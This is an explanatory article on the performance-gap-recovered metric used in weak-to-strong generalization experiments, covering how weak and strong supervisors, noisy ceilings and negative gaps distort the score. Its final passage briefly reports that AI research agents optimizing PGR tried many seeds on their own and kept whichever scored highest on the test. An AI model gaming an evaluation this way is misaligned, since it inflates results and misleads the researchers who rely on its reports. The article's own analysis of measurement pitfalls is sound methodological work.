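# The performance-gap-recovered metric with very weak and very strong supervisors

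## What performance gap recovered measures

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a score for experiments in which a capable AI model learns a task from labels produced by a less capable model. It measures how much of the performance gap between the two models the more capable one closes despite the poor supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI defined the score in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and later papers have kept their definition.

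The experiments stand in for a problem that was hard to study directly in 2023. Developers steer language models largely through human judgements of the models' output, which works as long as the judges can tell good output from bad. Human judges probably can't do that if a future model writes a million lines of complicated code. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They wanted to know whether the large model would copy its supervisor's mistakes or become more accurate than the labels it learned from. Researchers call the second outcome weak-to-strong generalization.

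### The experiment

One run goes as follows.

1. The researchers take examples with correct labels, for instance questions paired with a proposed answer and marked right or wrong, and split them in half. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half, which means continuing its training on this one task. The result is the *weak supervisor*.
2. The supervisor labels the second half.
3. The researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model on the supervisor's labels, without showing it the correct ones. This is the *strong student*.
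4. For comparison, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the same large model on correct labels.
5. All three models answer the same test items, and the researchers mark the answers against correct labels.

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues kept related examples, such as several answers to one question, in the same half, so the supervisor never labelled near-copies of its own training data. The labels for these tasks were probabilities, so the student received the supervisor's uncertainty as well as its predictions.

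The test yields three numbers. Weak performance (W) is the supervisor's score, weak-to-strong performance (S) is the student's, and the strong ceiling (C) is the score of the copy that learned from correct labels. Then

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

PGR is the student's *gain* over the supervisor divided by the *gap* between the supervisor and the comparison copy. In an invented example scored by accuracy, the supervisor answers 60% of the test items correctly, the student 75%, and the comparison copy 90%. The gain is 15 percentage points and the gap is 30, so PGR is 50%.

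The *shortfall* is the remaining difference between ceiling and student, C − S, which is also 15 points here. The gain and the shortfall add up to the gap, so PGR is the gain divided by their sum. PGR gives only the student's relative position between W and C, so you can't work out any of the three accuracies from a PGR of 50% alone.

The method has barely changed since, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines PGR with the same three models and formula. The formula also works with measures other than accuracy. When the interpretability team at EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the experiment, it used AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The same three models can have different PGRs in accuracy and AUROC, so a PGR means little without the underlying measure.

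### Reading the values

A PGR of 1 (or 100%; papers use both) means that the student scored as well as the copy trained on correct labels, so the supervisor's errors did not lower its test score. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor. EleutherAI points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its errors, must score 0. But a student can also score 0 without imitating its supervisor perfectly, if it has the same accuracy but gets quite different items wrong.

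PGR is negative when the student performs worse than its supervisor, and it exceeds 1 when the student beats the ceiling. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the score as ranging from 0 to 1, but the formula doesn't impose those limits.

Both happen in practice. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models, which score a chatbot's responses and learn to do so from pairs in which one response carries the mark of being preferred. They had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervise an 8-billion one, and a 1.7-billion Qwen model supervise another of 8 billion. Some of their students learned from the weak labels in the plain way ("naive" below). Others used the authors' own method, ANCHOR, which adds a penalty when training pulls the student's internal representations far from where pretraining left them. Four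 of their results, all in percent accuracy on the dataset that supplied the training examples, cover the possible readings:

| Models and dataset | Method | W | S | C | Gain | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | naive | 74.03 | 75.74 | 79.34 | 1.71 | 5.31 | 32.2% |
| Qwen, RAIL | ANCHOR | 89.31 | 89.31 | 91.98 | 0 | 2.67 | 0% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | naive | 75.74 | 72.68 | 79.23 | −3.06 | 3.49 | −87.7% |
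| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | ANCHOR | 69.47 | 72.86 | 72.64 | 3.39 | 3.17 | 106.9% |

The student in the third row did worse than its supervisor, which was right about three times in four. The student in the last row exceeded the ceiling by 0.22 points, which may be just noise.

All these readings assume that C is larger than W. If the comparison copy scored below the supervisor, the denominator would be negative, and a student that scored above both would get a negative PGR.

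### One scale for unlike tasks

Raw gains would have been hard to compare across the tasks Burns and colleagues used, because the tasks had such different performance ranges. The tasks were 22 language classification datasets on topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, a collection of chess puzzles, and OpenAI's in-house preference data, used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

Each kind of task has its own *chance level*, the score that guessing earns. Burns and colleagues turned every language dataset into yes-or-no questions and balanced the test sets so that each answer was correct half the time, which puts chance at 50%. Without this balancing, if "yes" were correct for 70% of the items, a model could score 70% by always answering "yes", without knowing anything. Chance is also 50% for picking the preferred one of two chatbot responses. In the chess puzzles, the model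 has to write out the best move when there may be dozens of legal moves, so guessing scores close to zero.

The tops of the ranges also differ. In the conference version of the paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) plot chess accuracy on an axis from 0 to 100% and reward-model accuracy on one from 60% to 72%. A three-point gain therefore covers 3% of the chess axis and a quarter of the reward-model axis.

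Dividing by the gap puts such tasks on one scale. In a second invented example, W is 62%, S is 65% and C is 68%. The gain is 3 points rather than 15, but PGR is again 50%, because in both examples the student got halfway from W to C, which is what the same model reaches with correct labels. That seems the right comparison for the question Burns and colleagues were asking, which was how much of a strong model's ability weak labels can bring out. It is less obviously right for deciding whether to use the student.

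Adding the same constant to W, S and C leaves PGR unchanged because the subtractions remove it. Multiplying all three by the same nonzero number also leaves PGR unchanged because the division cancels it. PGR is therefore the same whether it is calculated from accuracy, error rates, or accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores zero. This is convenient, but it also means that the formula doesn't include the chance level. On yes-or-no questions, it treats a supervisor's accuracy only as the baseline for measuring improvement, whether that accuracy is 51% or 75%.

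### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had roughly ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, by margins that depended heavily on the task.

- **Language tasks.** Even with very weak supervisors and far larger students, PGR (the median across the datasets) stayed above 20%. It rose with the size of the supervisor and with the size of the student, and for the largest students it was often above 50%.
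- **Chess puzzles.** With the smallest supervisors PGR was close to zero. It could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were near each other in size, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew.
- **Reward modelling.** PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even where the two models were fairly close in compute.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" treats the last result as the most worrying, since developers use reward models to turn human preferences into a training signal. It concludes that the usual methods of learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

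To raise PGR on the language tasks, the researchers also added a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), reports that GPT-4, trained with this method and a GPT-2-level supervisor, typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A student can apparently recover most of the gap and still perform a model generation below its full capability.

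These numbers come from models that are now old. The broad finding for language tasks has held up on open models. EleutherAI, using a half-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. The reward-modelling figure is harder to update. In tests by Le and colleagues, plain training on weak labels gave the Llama student PGRs from 32% to 146% across six preference datasets, compared with OpenAI's 10%. But the data and models differ from OpenAI's, and the gaps were small, at most 5.31 points. Under the same training, the Qwen student's PGRs ranged from −89% to more than 1,000%, and neither extreme is reliable.

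PGR has also become a target for automated research. Wen and colleagues had nine AI agents try to raise it on a chat-preference dataset. Two of the human authors had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods, and the agents reached 0.97 within five days. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, adds that the agents' best method scored 0.94 when the researchers applied it to mathematics and 0.47 when they applied it to coding. Because agents now search for anything that raises PGR, understanding what can raise it matters more than it did in 2023.

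### Three estimates and a movable ceiling

W, S and C are estimates, each based on a limited set of test items and particular training runs. The HelpSteer3 test set that Le and colleagues used has 915 pairs, which at an accuracy near 75% implies a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of about 1.4 points. Scores also vary between training runs. Across three seeds, which set the random starting points of the runs, the Llama scores on this dataset had standard deviations of 0.77 points for the supervisor, 0.72 for the naive student and 0.37 for the ceiling. These uncertainties are large relative to the student's total gain of 1.71 points, so the experiment does not support reporting PGR to a tenth of a percent, as in "32.2%".

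The ceiling also depends on the researchers' choices. Burns and colleagues say that it should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows", but they measure how well one training recipe works when the labels are correct. In their reward-modelling experiments, they gave the strong model an extra round of training on the text of the conversations, ignoring the human ratings, before the main fine-tuning. This improved both the student and the copy that learned from correct labels, so they recomputed the ceiling, C, with the extra round included. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The same student would have scored higher if they had kept the old, lower ceiling.

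The ceiling, C, is a reference point that students can exceed. ANCHOR students scored on average 0.11 points above it on the datasets they had trained on. Noise could explain a difference this small. Alternatively, the penalty may help the model whichever labels it learns from, in which case the comparison copy should have been trained with it too.

S moves with the recipe as well. Burns and colleagues found that students often improve at first and then get worse as they begin to fit the supervisor's errors. Halting the training at the best moment, as judged by correct labels, raised PGR by around 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. (They call this cheating, since in the situation the experiment imitates there would be no correct labels to consult.)

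When the supervisor is nearly as accurate as the ceiling, the gap between them approaches zero, and small errors in the three scores can change PGR a lot. In one of the Qwen tests by Le and colleagues, the gap was 0.08 points, so a student that gained 1.23 points had a PGR of 1,537.5%. When the supervisor is barely better than guessing, the gap is wide and PGR is stable, but a poor student can still get a respectable PGR because the supervisor's accuracy is so low. If W is 51% and C is 90%, a student that answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly has a PGR of 49%, about the same as that of the student in the first example, which answered 75% correctly.

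## Why the same student scores differently under different supervisors

The supervisor's accuracy, W, appears in both the gain and the gap in the PGR formula, so changing the supervisor can change PGR a lot even if the student's accuracy stays the same. Measurement error makes this effect worse but doesn't cause it, so the invented examples below treat every score as exact.

### Holding the student or the gain constant

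Suppose a student answers 80% of the test items correctly under every supervisor, and the ceiling is 90%. If the supervisor scored 50%, the student has gained 30 of a possible 40 points, and PGR is 75%. If the supervisor scored 70%, the student has gained 10 of a possible 20, and PGR is 50%. PGR is 0 if the supervisor scored 80%, and negative if it scored between 80% and 90%.

If the student instead always beats its supervisor by 2 points, PGR moves the other way, from 5% with a supervisor at 50% to 200% with a supervisor at 89%.

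| W | Gain if S = 80% | PGR if S = 80% | S if gain = 2 points | PGR if gain = 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 75% | 52% | 5% |
| 70% | 10 | 50% | 72% | 10% |
| 80% | 0 | 0% | 82% | 20% |
| 85% | −5 | −100% | 87% | 40% |
| 88% | −8 | −400% | 90% | 100% |
| 89% | −9 | −900% | 91% | 200% |

Both patterns follow from the formula. The gain equals the gap minus the shortfall, so PGR can also take the form

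PGR = 1 − (C − S) / (C − W)

With the student at 80%, the shortfall C − S stays at 10 points while a better supervisor shrinks the gap C − W. The subtracted fraction therefore grows and PGR falls, slowly at first and then very fast. Raising the supervisor from 50% to 51% lowers PGR by 0.6 percentage points, while raising it from 85% to 86% lowers PGR by 50. In the constant-gain case, PGR is 2 / (C − W), so it rises as the gap shrinks.

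Real students usually fall between these cases, because better labels tend to produce a better student. With a constant ceiling, PGR stays level if the student improves by 1 − PGR points for every point the supervisor improves. The gain stays level only if the student improves by a full point. Between those two rates, PGR rises while the gain falls. For instance, let W be 70%, S 80% and C 90%, so that PGR is 50% and the gain is 10 points. Then replace the supervisor with one that scores 74%:

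| New S | New gain | New PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 7 | 44% |
| 83% | 9 | 56% |
| 85% | 11 | 69% |

The student has improved in every row. PGR and the gain both fall in the first row and both rise in the last, but in the middle row they move in opposite directions.

The middle row resembles a theoretical result in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026). They studied two-layer networks in which a wider network is a stronger one, and found conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of its teacher's. Suppose the student's error equals that square and the ceiling has no error. A teacher with an error of 0.4 then produces a student with an error of 0.16, a gain of 0.24 and a PGR of 60%. A teacher with an error of 0.1 produces a student with an error of 0.01, a gain of only 0.09 but a PGR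 of 90%. The squared relation holds for one simple kind of target function, and they also found weaker improvement or none for other targets and stopping times.

PGR can also fall while the student improves, as in the first row. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses linear models trained on the features of pretrained networks. In these models, the supervisor's error comes from noise in the labels it learned from and from limits on what its features can express. A student with different features averages out much of the noise, but it can inherit the errors caused by the supervisor's limits. Giving the supervisor more labelled examples reduces the noise, which lowers the student's error. PGR can still fall, because a larger share of the supervisor's remaining error is of the kind the student can't remove.

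The researchers derived this for a lower bound on PGR and then saw it in experiments. In one, the models estimated people's ages from photographs, and PGR fell as the supervisor received more labelled photographs. PGR rose when the researchers added random noise to the training labels, so an experimenter could apparently raise the score by making the data worse.

### A change of student can reverse the ranking

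PGR also depends on the ceiling, the upper end of the gap, which usually changes when the student does. Burns and colleagues ran a small experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories. The supervisor, an old image classifier called AlexNet, labelled 40,000 images for two students. Each student was a linear classifier on top of a frozen network, either ResNet-50 or ViT-B/8, that had learned from images without category labels. The researchers tested the students on 10,000 other images.

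| Student | W | S | C | Gain | Shortfall | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 | 3.0 | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 | 10.7 | 41.5% |

The ViT student has the lower PGR, but it gained almost twice as much over the same supervisor and is 3.5 points more accurate. It also scored half a point above the ResNet ceiling, though with 10,000 test images that lead may be noise. To match the ResNet student's PGR, it would have needed 67.2% accuracy.

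The ResNet student has the higher PGR because training on AlexNet's labels gave it a larger share of the improvement it would get from correct labels. The ViT student is still the better choice for someone who has only AlexNet's labels and wants the best classifier.

### What a trend in PGR implies

"Weak-to-strong learning improves with supervisor strength" could mean that the student's accuracy rises, that its gain rises or that PGR rises. These are separate claims, but a trend in PGR does settle some of them. If the scores are exact and PGR starts between 0 and 1, the formula allows the following conclusions:

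| Change | If PGR rises | If PGR falls |
|---|---|---|
| Better supervisor, same ceiling | The student is more accurate; the gain may be larger or smaller | The gain is smaller; the student may be more or less accurate |
| Same supervisor, higher ceiling | The gain is larger and the student is more accurate | The shortfall is larger; the student may be more or less accurate |

On the language tasks, where Burns and colleagues found that PGR rose with the size of the supervisor, the first row applies. For a given student, better supervisors must have produced more accurate students. The PGR trend doesn't establish that those students improved on their supervisors by more points. PGR also rose with the size of the student, and this is the stronger finding. A larger student normally has a higher ceiling, so a rising PGR means that the gain grew faster than the gap. (These are trends in the median,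 so they need not hold for every dataset.)

On the chess puzzles, PGR fell as the student grew. PGR can fall even when students keep improving, as it did in the ImageNet pair, where the stronger student was clearly more accurate. On chess, however, accuracy flattened as the distance between supervisor and student grew, and Burns and colleagues thought the largest students might even be getting worse.

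PGR can still be used to compare training methods that share the same supervisor and the same ceiling. W and C are then constants, so PGR, the gain and the student's accuracy all rank the methods in the same order. For example, Burns and colleagues trained a chain of progressively larger chess models, each on the labels of the one before. The final students had both a higher PGR and higher accuracy than students trained directly on the first supervisor's labels.

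### Supervisors with the same accuracy

Accuracy also doesn't fully describe a supervisor's strength. Burns and colleagues started from correct labels and flipped enough of them to match the accuracy of a real weak model. They made several versions, including one with labels flipped at random and one with the labels of the longest examples flipped. PGR varied widely between versions, although W was the same in each. Random errors did little harm because they gave the student no pattern to learn. Errors on the longest examples follow an easy rule, and students soon began to reproduce them.

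*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this for students that learn by linear methods. Such a student drops the part of the supervisor's error that its own features can't represent and inherits the rest. In the paper's example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A curve of PGR against supervisor accuracy therefore mixes at least two things: how often the supervisors are wrong and how easily the student can learn their mistakes.

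Li and Cai also prove that choosing supervision to maximize the gain can produce a much worse student than choosing it to minimize the student's error. The same mistake is possible with accuracy scores. In an invented example with a ceiling of 90%, one supervisor scores 60% and produces a student that scores 75%, while another scores 80% and produces a student that scores 84%. The first supervisor has the larger gain (15 points against 4) and the higher PGR (50% against 40%). But the second produces the better student by 9 points, so neither the gain nor PGR can replace S for choosing a supervisor.

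### Separating a cause from the distance between the models

The gap between two models' accuracies can also confound the search for other causes of success. If a property of the supervisor correlates with that gap, it will seem to predict how much the student improves, even if it has no effect of its own.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested the hypothesis that students learn more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. They measured similarity as agreement beyond what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance, so only agreement above that level counts. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks.

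The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, so students tended to gain more where the models were less alike. But the supervisor's lead in accuracy over the student could explain some of this, since a student that starts far behind has more to learn. Goel and colleagues calculated a partial correlation, which compares only the parts of similarity and gain that the accuracy gap doesn't predict, and got −0.35. Squaring the two figures shows roughly how much the relationship weakens, from about 72% of the variation in gain to about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained.

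Their "gain" is the student's improvement over its own accuracy before it was trained on the weak labels, not S − W. On average, the students started at 75.1%, the supervisors scored 79.2% and the trained students reached 82.5%. The gain is therefore 7.4 points by their definition and 3.3 by S − W, which PGR uses. They avoided PGR because they doubted its ceiling. Training on correct labels gave an average of 86.3%, but they estimated that a student that also acquired all of its supervisor's knowledge could reach 89.2%. PGR calculated from these averages is 46% with the first ceiling and 33% with the second.

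The partial correlation is significant at the 1% level if the 180 runs are treated as independent, but they probably shouldn't be. Goel and colleagues note that similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models, so the runs may be worth not much more than 15 independent observations. A partial correlation of −0.35 from 15 observations could easily be chance. Goel and colleagues also dropped three weak models that had sometimes made students worse, and a dataset on which both models often scored below 60%, so the result provides little evidence about very weak supervisors. Dong and colleagues did find an effect in the same direction, with higher PGR where the two models' features overlapped less. Similarity probably matters, but much less than the correlation of −0.85 suggests.

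### The case for a fraction

Despite these problems, a fraction is the right way to measure how much of the available improvement the student obtained. If the ceiling is 90%, a student that gains 2 points over a supervisor at 88% has obtained 100% of the available improvement. A student that gains 2 points over a supervisor at 50% has obtained only 2 of the 40 available points, or 5%. The raw gain is the same in both cases, so it doesn't capture this difference.

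Researchers have made this argument about other kinds of training too. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) compares how much a model improves on different skills after training on its own output. A skill that starts lower will gain more raw points for the same effort, so the paper divides each gain by the distance between the starting score and a perfect one. This may still be unfair, since low-scoring skills might improve more on any scale. The paper therefore requires the skill of interest to improve more than a second skill that started about equally low. Comparisons of PGR across supervisors rarely include such a control.

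*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) compares the errors of student and supervisor directly to determine whether the student has outperformed its supervisor, and uses PGR only to measure how much ability the student has recovered. This seems sensible. PGR works less well as a measure of supervisor quality because the amount available to recover changes with every supervisor. The student at 80% whose supervisor scored 89% has a PGR of −900% because it fell 9 points behind when only 1 point was available to gain. That PGR is correct but harder to interpret than the 9-point difference.

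## Supervisors close to the ceiling: a denominator near zero

The examples in the previous section treated W, S and C as exact. In practice each has some measurement error, and when the supervisor is close to the ceiling, a one-point error can turn a middling PGR into a perfect or a negative one. Suppose a supervisor scores 88%, its student scores 89% and the true ceiling is 90%, so that PGR should be 50%. The third column below gives the PGR that researchers would report if they mismeasured the ceiling slightly. The last column does the same for a supervisor at 60% and a student at 75%.

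| Measured C | Gap if W = 88% | PGR if W = 88%, S = 89% | PGR if W = 60%, S = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 3 | 33% | 48% |
| 90% | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 89% | 1 | 100% | 52% |
| 88% | 0 | undefined | 54% |
| 87% | −1 | −100% | 56% |

A three-point error in the ceiling changes PGR by less than six percentage points with the distant supervisor, but a one-point error can double it with the near-peer supervisor. Errors in opposite directions also don't cancel. With the near-peer supervisor, measuring the 90% ceiling as 91% lowers PGR by 17 percentage points and measuring it as 89% raises PGR by 50, so two experiments with these errors would average 67% instead of 50%.

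Errors in the other two scores distort PGR similarly. If the ceiling is 90% and the researchers measure the student at 88% or 90% instead of 89%, PGR is 0% or 100%. Errors in C affect PGR most when the student scores near the ceiling, and errors in W when the student has barely improved on its supervisor.

### When the gap is negative

If the ceiling scores below the supervisor, C − W is negative and PGR ranks students in reverse order of accuracy. A student that beats its supervisor then gets a negative PGR. In the last row of the table, the student gained a point over its supervisor and got −100%. A student at 86%, worse than both the supervisor and the ceiling, would have got +200%.

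Guo and Yang (2024) ran into this problem in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*. They asked the supervisor several variants of each question, with the options reordered or the wording changed. One of their methods keeps only the half of the questions that the supervisor answered most consistently. The other keeps every question but gives more weight to the more frequent answers. In one set of experiments, the supervisor was Mistral-7B and the student was Llama3-8B, two open models of about the same size. The performance gap was very small or negative on three of the four datasets: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage), ETHICS (everyday moral judgements) and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems).

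| Dataset | W | C | Gap | Test items | Gap in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 89.4% | 89.1% | −0.3 | 5,000 | −15 |
| ETHICS | 89.4% | 86.5% | −2.9 | not stated | −29 per 1,000 |
| GSM8K | 11.6% | 12.6% | 1.0 | 1,319 | about 13 |

Guo and Yang call PGR "invalid" when the supervisor beats the ceiling, and they printed dashes for HellaSwag and ETHICS. That was the right choice, as the missing values show when calculated from their accuracies:

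| Dataset | Student's training | S | Gain | PGR by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | plain | 86.6% | −2.8 | +933% |
| HellaSwag | filtered | 90.0% | +0.6 | −200% |
| ETHICS | plain | 66.9% | −22.5 | +776% |
| ETHICS | filtered | 85.9% | −3.5 | +121% |

The best student in this table has the lowest PGR. Both ETHICS students did worse than their supervisor and the ceiling, yet both would have a PGR above 1.

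The two negative gaps probably have different causes. On HellaSwag, the standard error of a single accuracy is about 0.4 points, which is more than the gap, so we can't tell which model is better. Repeating the experiment could easily make the gap positive and reverse the sign of every PGR value calculated from it. The ETHICS gap is nearly ten times larger. When Mistral-7B served as the strong model for a different supervisor, it scored 89.8% on ETHICS with correct labels. Mistral seems to have been better than Llama on this dataset under this training recipe, which would make the "strong" student the weaker model.

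A rule that rejects only negative gaps also misses half the problem. Guo and Yang would have printed a PGR for a HellaSwag gap of +0.3 points, although it would have been just as uncertain as the gap of −0.3. (Leaving out only the negative gaps also biases any average over datasets.)

### A small gap on a hard task

On GSM8K the gap was positive, so Guo and Yang reported PGRs. The plain student scored 9.2%, for a PGR of −243%, and a student trained with reweighted answers scored 12.4%, for a PGR of +85%. A difference of 42 questions out of 1,319 changed PGR by more than 300 percentage points.

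The gap between Mistral and Llama was small because both models failed nearly nine questions in ten, so a supervisor can be close to the ceiling on a task that both models do badly. The gap was also no larger than the difference between two copies of Mistral-7B trained on different data. Guo and Yang trained one copy on half of the GSM8K training data to make the supervisor, and another on the other half to make a ceiling for other experiments. The first scored 11.6% and the second 12.6%. With a gap this small, calculating PGR from the rounded accuracies gives the 12.4% student a PGR of 80% instead of 85%.

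The task was hard partly because Guo and Yang prompted the models to give the numerical answer on the first line and the explanation on the second, so the models had to answer before working anything out. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, let models reason step by step, and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B scored 74.8% on the same test. When both models do badly, changing the format of the task may help more than adding test items.

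### Why a ceiling comes out low

Several things can push the measured ceiling below the supervisor, the student or both.

A strong model trained on a few hundred correct labels may do worse than one trained on many thousands of slightly wrong labels. Dong and colleagues measure this separately from PGR with an "outperforming ratio", which divides the error of a strong model trained on a limited set of correct labels by the error of the student. A ratio above 1 means the student is better, which is useful to know if correct labels are scarce. If the limited model were used as the ceiling for PGR, and it still beat the supervisor, PGR would exceed 100% whenever the ratio exceeded 1. That would show only that the student had enough data to make up for its worse labels.

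Guo and Yang gave some students an advantage of this kind. They asked each question in several forms, which produced more training examples than the original dataset contained, and the HellaSwag student that beat the ceiling was trained on this larger set. When they cut the number of examples back to that of the original dataset, the filtered student scored 87.4%, below both the supervisor and the ceiling.

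**Tuning and stopping.** The best settings for noisy labels may differ from the best settings for correct ones, so a researcher who tunes only the student will tend to get a low ceiling. On the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, using correct labels instead of weak ones to choose when to stop training added 10 percentage points of PGR. They note that picking the best point on a noisy test slightly overstates accuracy. If only the student's stopping point is picked this way, the student can score higher than a ceiling model that is at least as good.

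A single training run can turn out badly by chance. An unlucky seed that lowers the ceiling by half a point barely changes a gap of 30 points but halves a gap of one point.

The strong model may not be strong at the task. Burns and colleagues found language datasets on which larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves an extreme version for a simplified learning problem, in which a model must find the one direction in a high-dimensional space that determines the labels. A randomly initialized model starts almost perpendicular to that direction. Its training signal is too faint to overcome the noise in the examples, so it learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels. The supervisor already points partly in the right direction, so it beats this "ceiling". Real experiments avoid the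 extreme case by using pretrained models, but pretraining that covers a task poorly could produce a milder one.

Goel and colleagues looked at the test items that the supervisor got right and the ceiling copy got wrong. Students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42.2% of these correctly, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of these correct answers could be due to chance, because a second ceiling copy with a different seed would probably get some of the items right too. The items made up only about 3% of the tests, so they added roughly 1.2 points to the students' accuracy. That hardly matters if the gap is wide, but it could put a student above the ceiling if the gap is only a point or two.

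More than one ceiling can also be reasonable. Le and colleagues tested their reward models on datasets other than the one used for training. On average, students trained with their ANCHOR method scored 5.45 points below a strong model trained on correct labels from the *new* dataset, but only 0.23 points below one trained on correct labels from the *original* dataset. The first comparison includes the difficulty of moving to unfamiliar data, while the second isolates the harm done by weak labels. The second is therefore better for measuring that harm, but its ceiling will usually be closer to the supervisor's performance, which makes PGR less stable.

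### Scores above 100%

A PGR above 100% could mean that weak supervision taught the student something that correct labels did not, or that the ceiling was too low. Two papers from 2025 report several such scores, and the evidence suggests that most of these scores resulted from a ceiling that was too low or from noise.

Shi and colleagues used instruction-tuned models as supervisors and much larger base models, which had only been pretrained, as students. The supervisor answered each maths question ten times, and the student first trained on the questions where the answers mostly agreed. That student then answered the discarded questions itself. Its confident answers joined the training set, and the original strong model trained again on the combined data. The best results on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, were:

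| Models and test | W | S | C | Gap | Lead over ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8% | 81.5% | 80.4% | 5.6 | 1.1 | 120.5% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8% | 35.2% | 33.2% | 9.4 | 2.0 | 121.3% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 8.2 | 2.2 | 126.8% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4% | 72.9% | 75.7% | 27.3 | −2.7 | 90.0% |

The student in the last row gained 24.6 points, more than twice as much as any other, and has the lowest PGR. The three scores above 100% all come from gaps of less than ten points. (A small gap doesn't guarantee a high score. On a science quiz with gaps of 6.2 and 9.7 points, the same method got 66% and 61%.)

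The leads over the ceiling are only about 15 questions on GSM8K and 10 or 11 of the 500 on MATH, each roughly one standard error of a single accuracy. Each lead also comes from the best of 20 to 24 combinations of confidence thresholds that Shi and colleagues compared on the same test questions, whereas each ceiling is a single score. Choosing the best of that many noisy results favours one that is high partly by chance.

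Because 500 questions might be too few, Shi and colleagues retested the DeepSeek models on about 5,000 MATH questions. The PGR of 126.8% fell to 107.2%, and a first-stage PGR of 119.5% fell to 98.5%. They attribute the lower scores to the supervisor, which did worse on the larger test. But putting the supervisor's new accuracy into the original calculation lowers 126.8% only to about 121%. Most of the fall came from the student's lead over the ceiling shrinking from 2.2 points to 0.8. Being about level with the ceiling is still a good result for the student, but it is no longer evidence that weak labels are better than correct ones.

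The Llama result on GSM8K is harder to dismiss as a lucky pick, since 10 of the 16 second-stage settings beat the ceiling. However, they are all compared with the same ceiling score, so if that score was measured too low, every setting would look better than it is. There is also a reason to expect a low ceiling. The supervisor's developer had already instruction-tuned it, and its worked solutions may have taught the student a way of reasoning that the ceiling copy never saw. In that case the student learned something useful, but training on correct labels did not bring out the most the strong model could do.

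*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses PGR's formula with a different ceiling and calls the result "reasoning gap recovered". The ceiling is the strong model after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The supervisor is a smaller model trained the same way, and the student learns by imitating its written reasoning. The score can exceed 1, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that imperfect reasoning can sometimes teach a model more than reinforcement learning does.

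Their scores above 100% provide little support for that. One student got 116.7% on AMC, a maths competition, by scoring 62.5% against a ceiling of 57.5%, a lead of two questions on a 40-question test. That student had also trained only on solutions whose final answers were correct, and selecting those requires correct labels. The student that imitated all of the supervisor's solutions scored 52.5%, below the ceiling. In another experiment, a 32-billion-parameter student with a 14-billion-parameter supervisor got 187.5% on MATH by gaining 3 points, which implies a gap of only eight questions out of 500.

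The same paper keeps a negative gap in its results. On AMC, a 7-billion-parameter supervisor scored 65% and the 14-billion-parameter ceiling scored 60%. The paper reports 150% of the gap recovered for a student that scored 57.5%, worse than both, and only 50% for a better student that scored 62.5%. The 150% is included in the worse student's five-test average of 52.6% gap recovered, even though that student's average accuracy was 49.9%, lower than its supervisor's 50.5%.

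### Checking the ceiling

The easiest precaution is to choose models whose performance differs widely. Wen and colleagues chose their pair partly because of the "substantial performance gap" between them. When the gap has to be small, researchers need to put as much work into the ceiling model as into the student.

Researchers should train the ceiling, the supervisor and the student with several seeds each and use the mean score for each. Using the student's best seed instead undoes the benefit of averaging. Wen and colleagues' AI agents, on their own, tried many seeds and built on whichever scored highest on the test.

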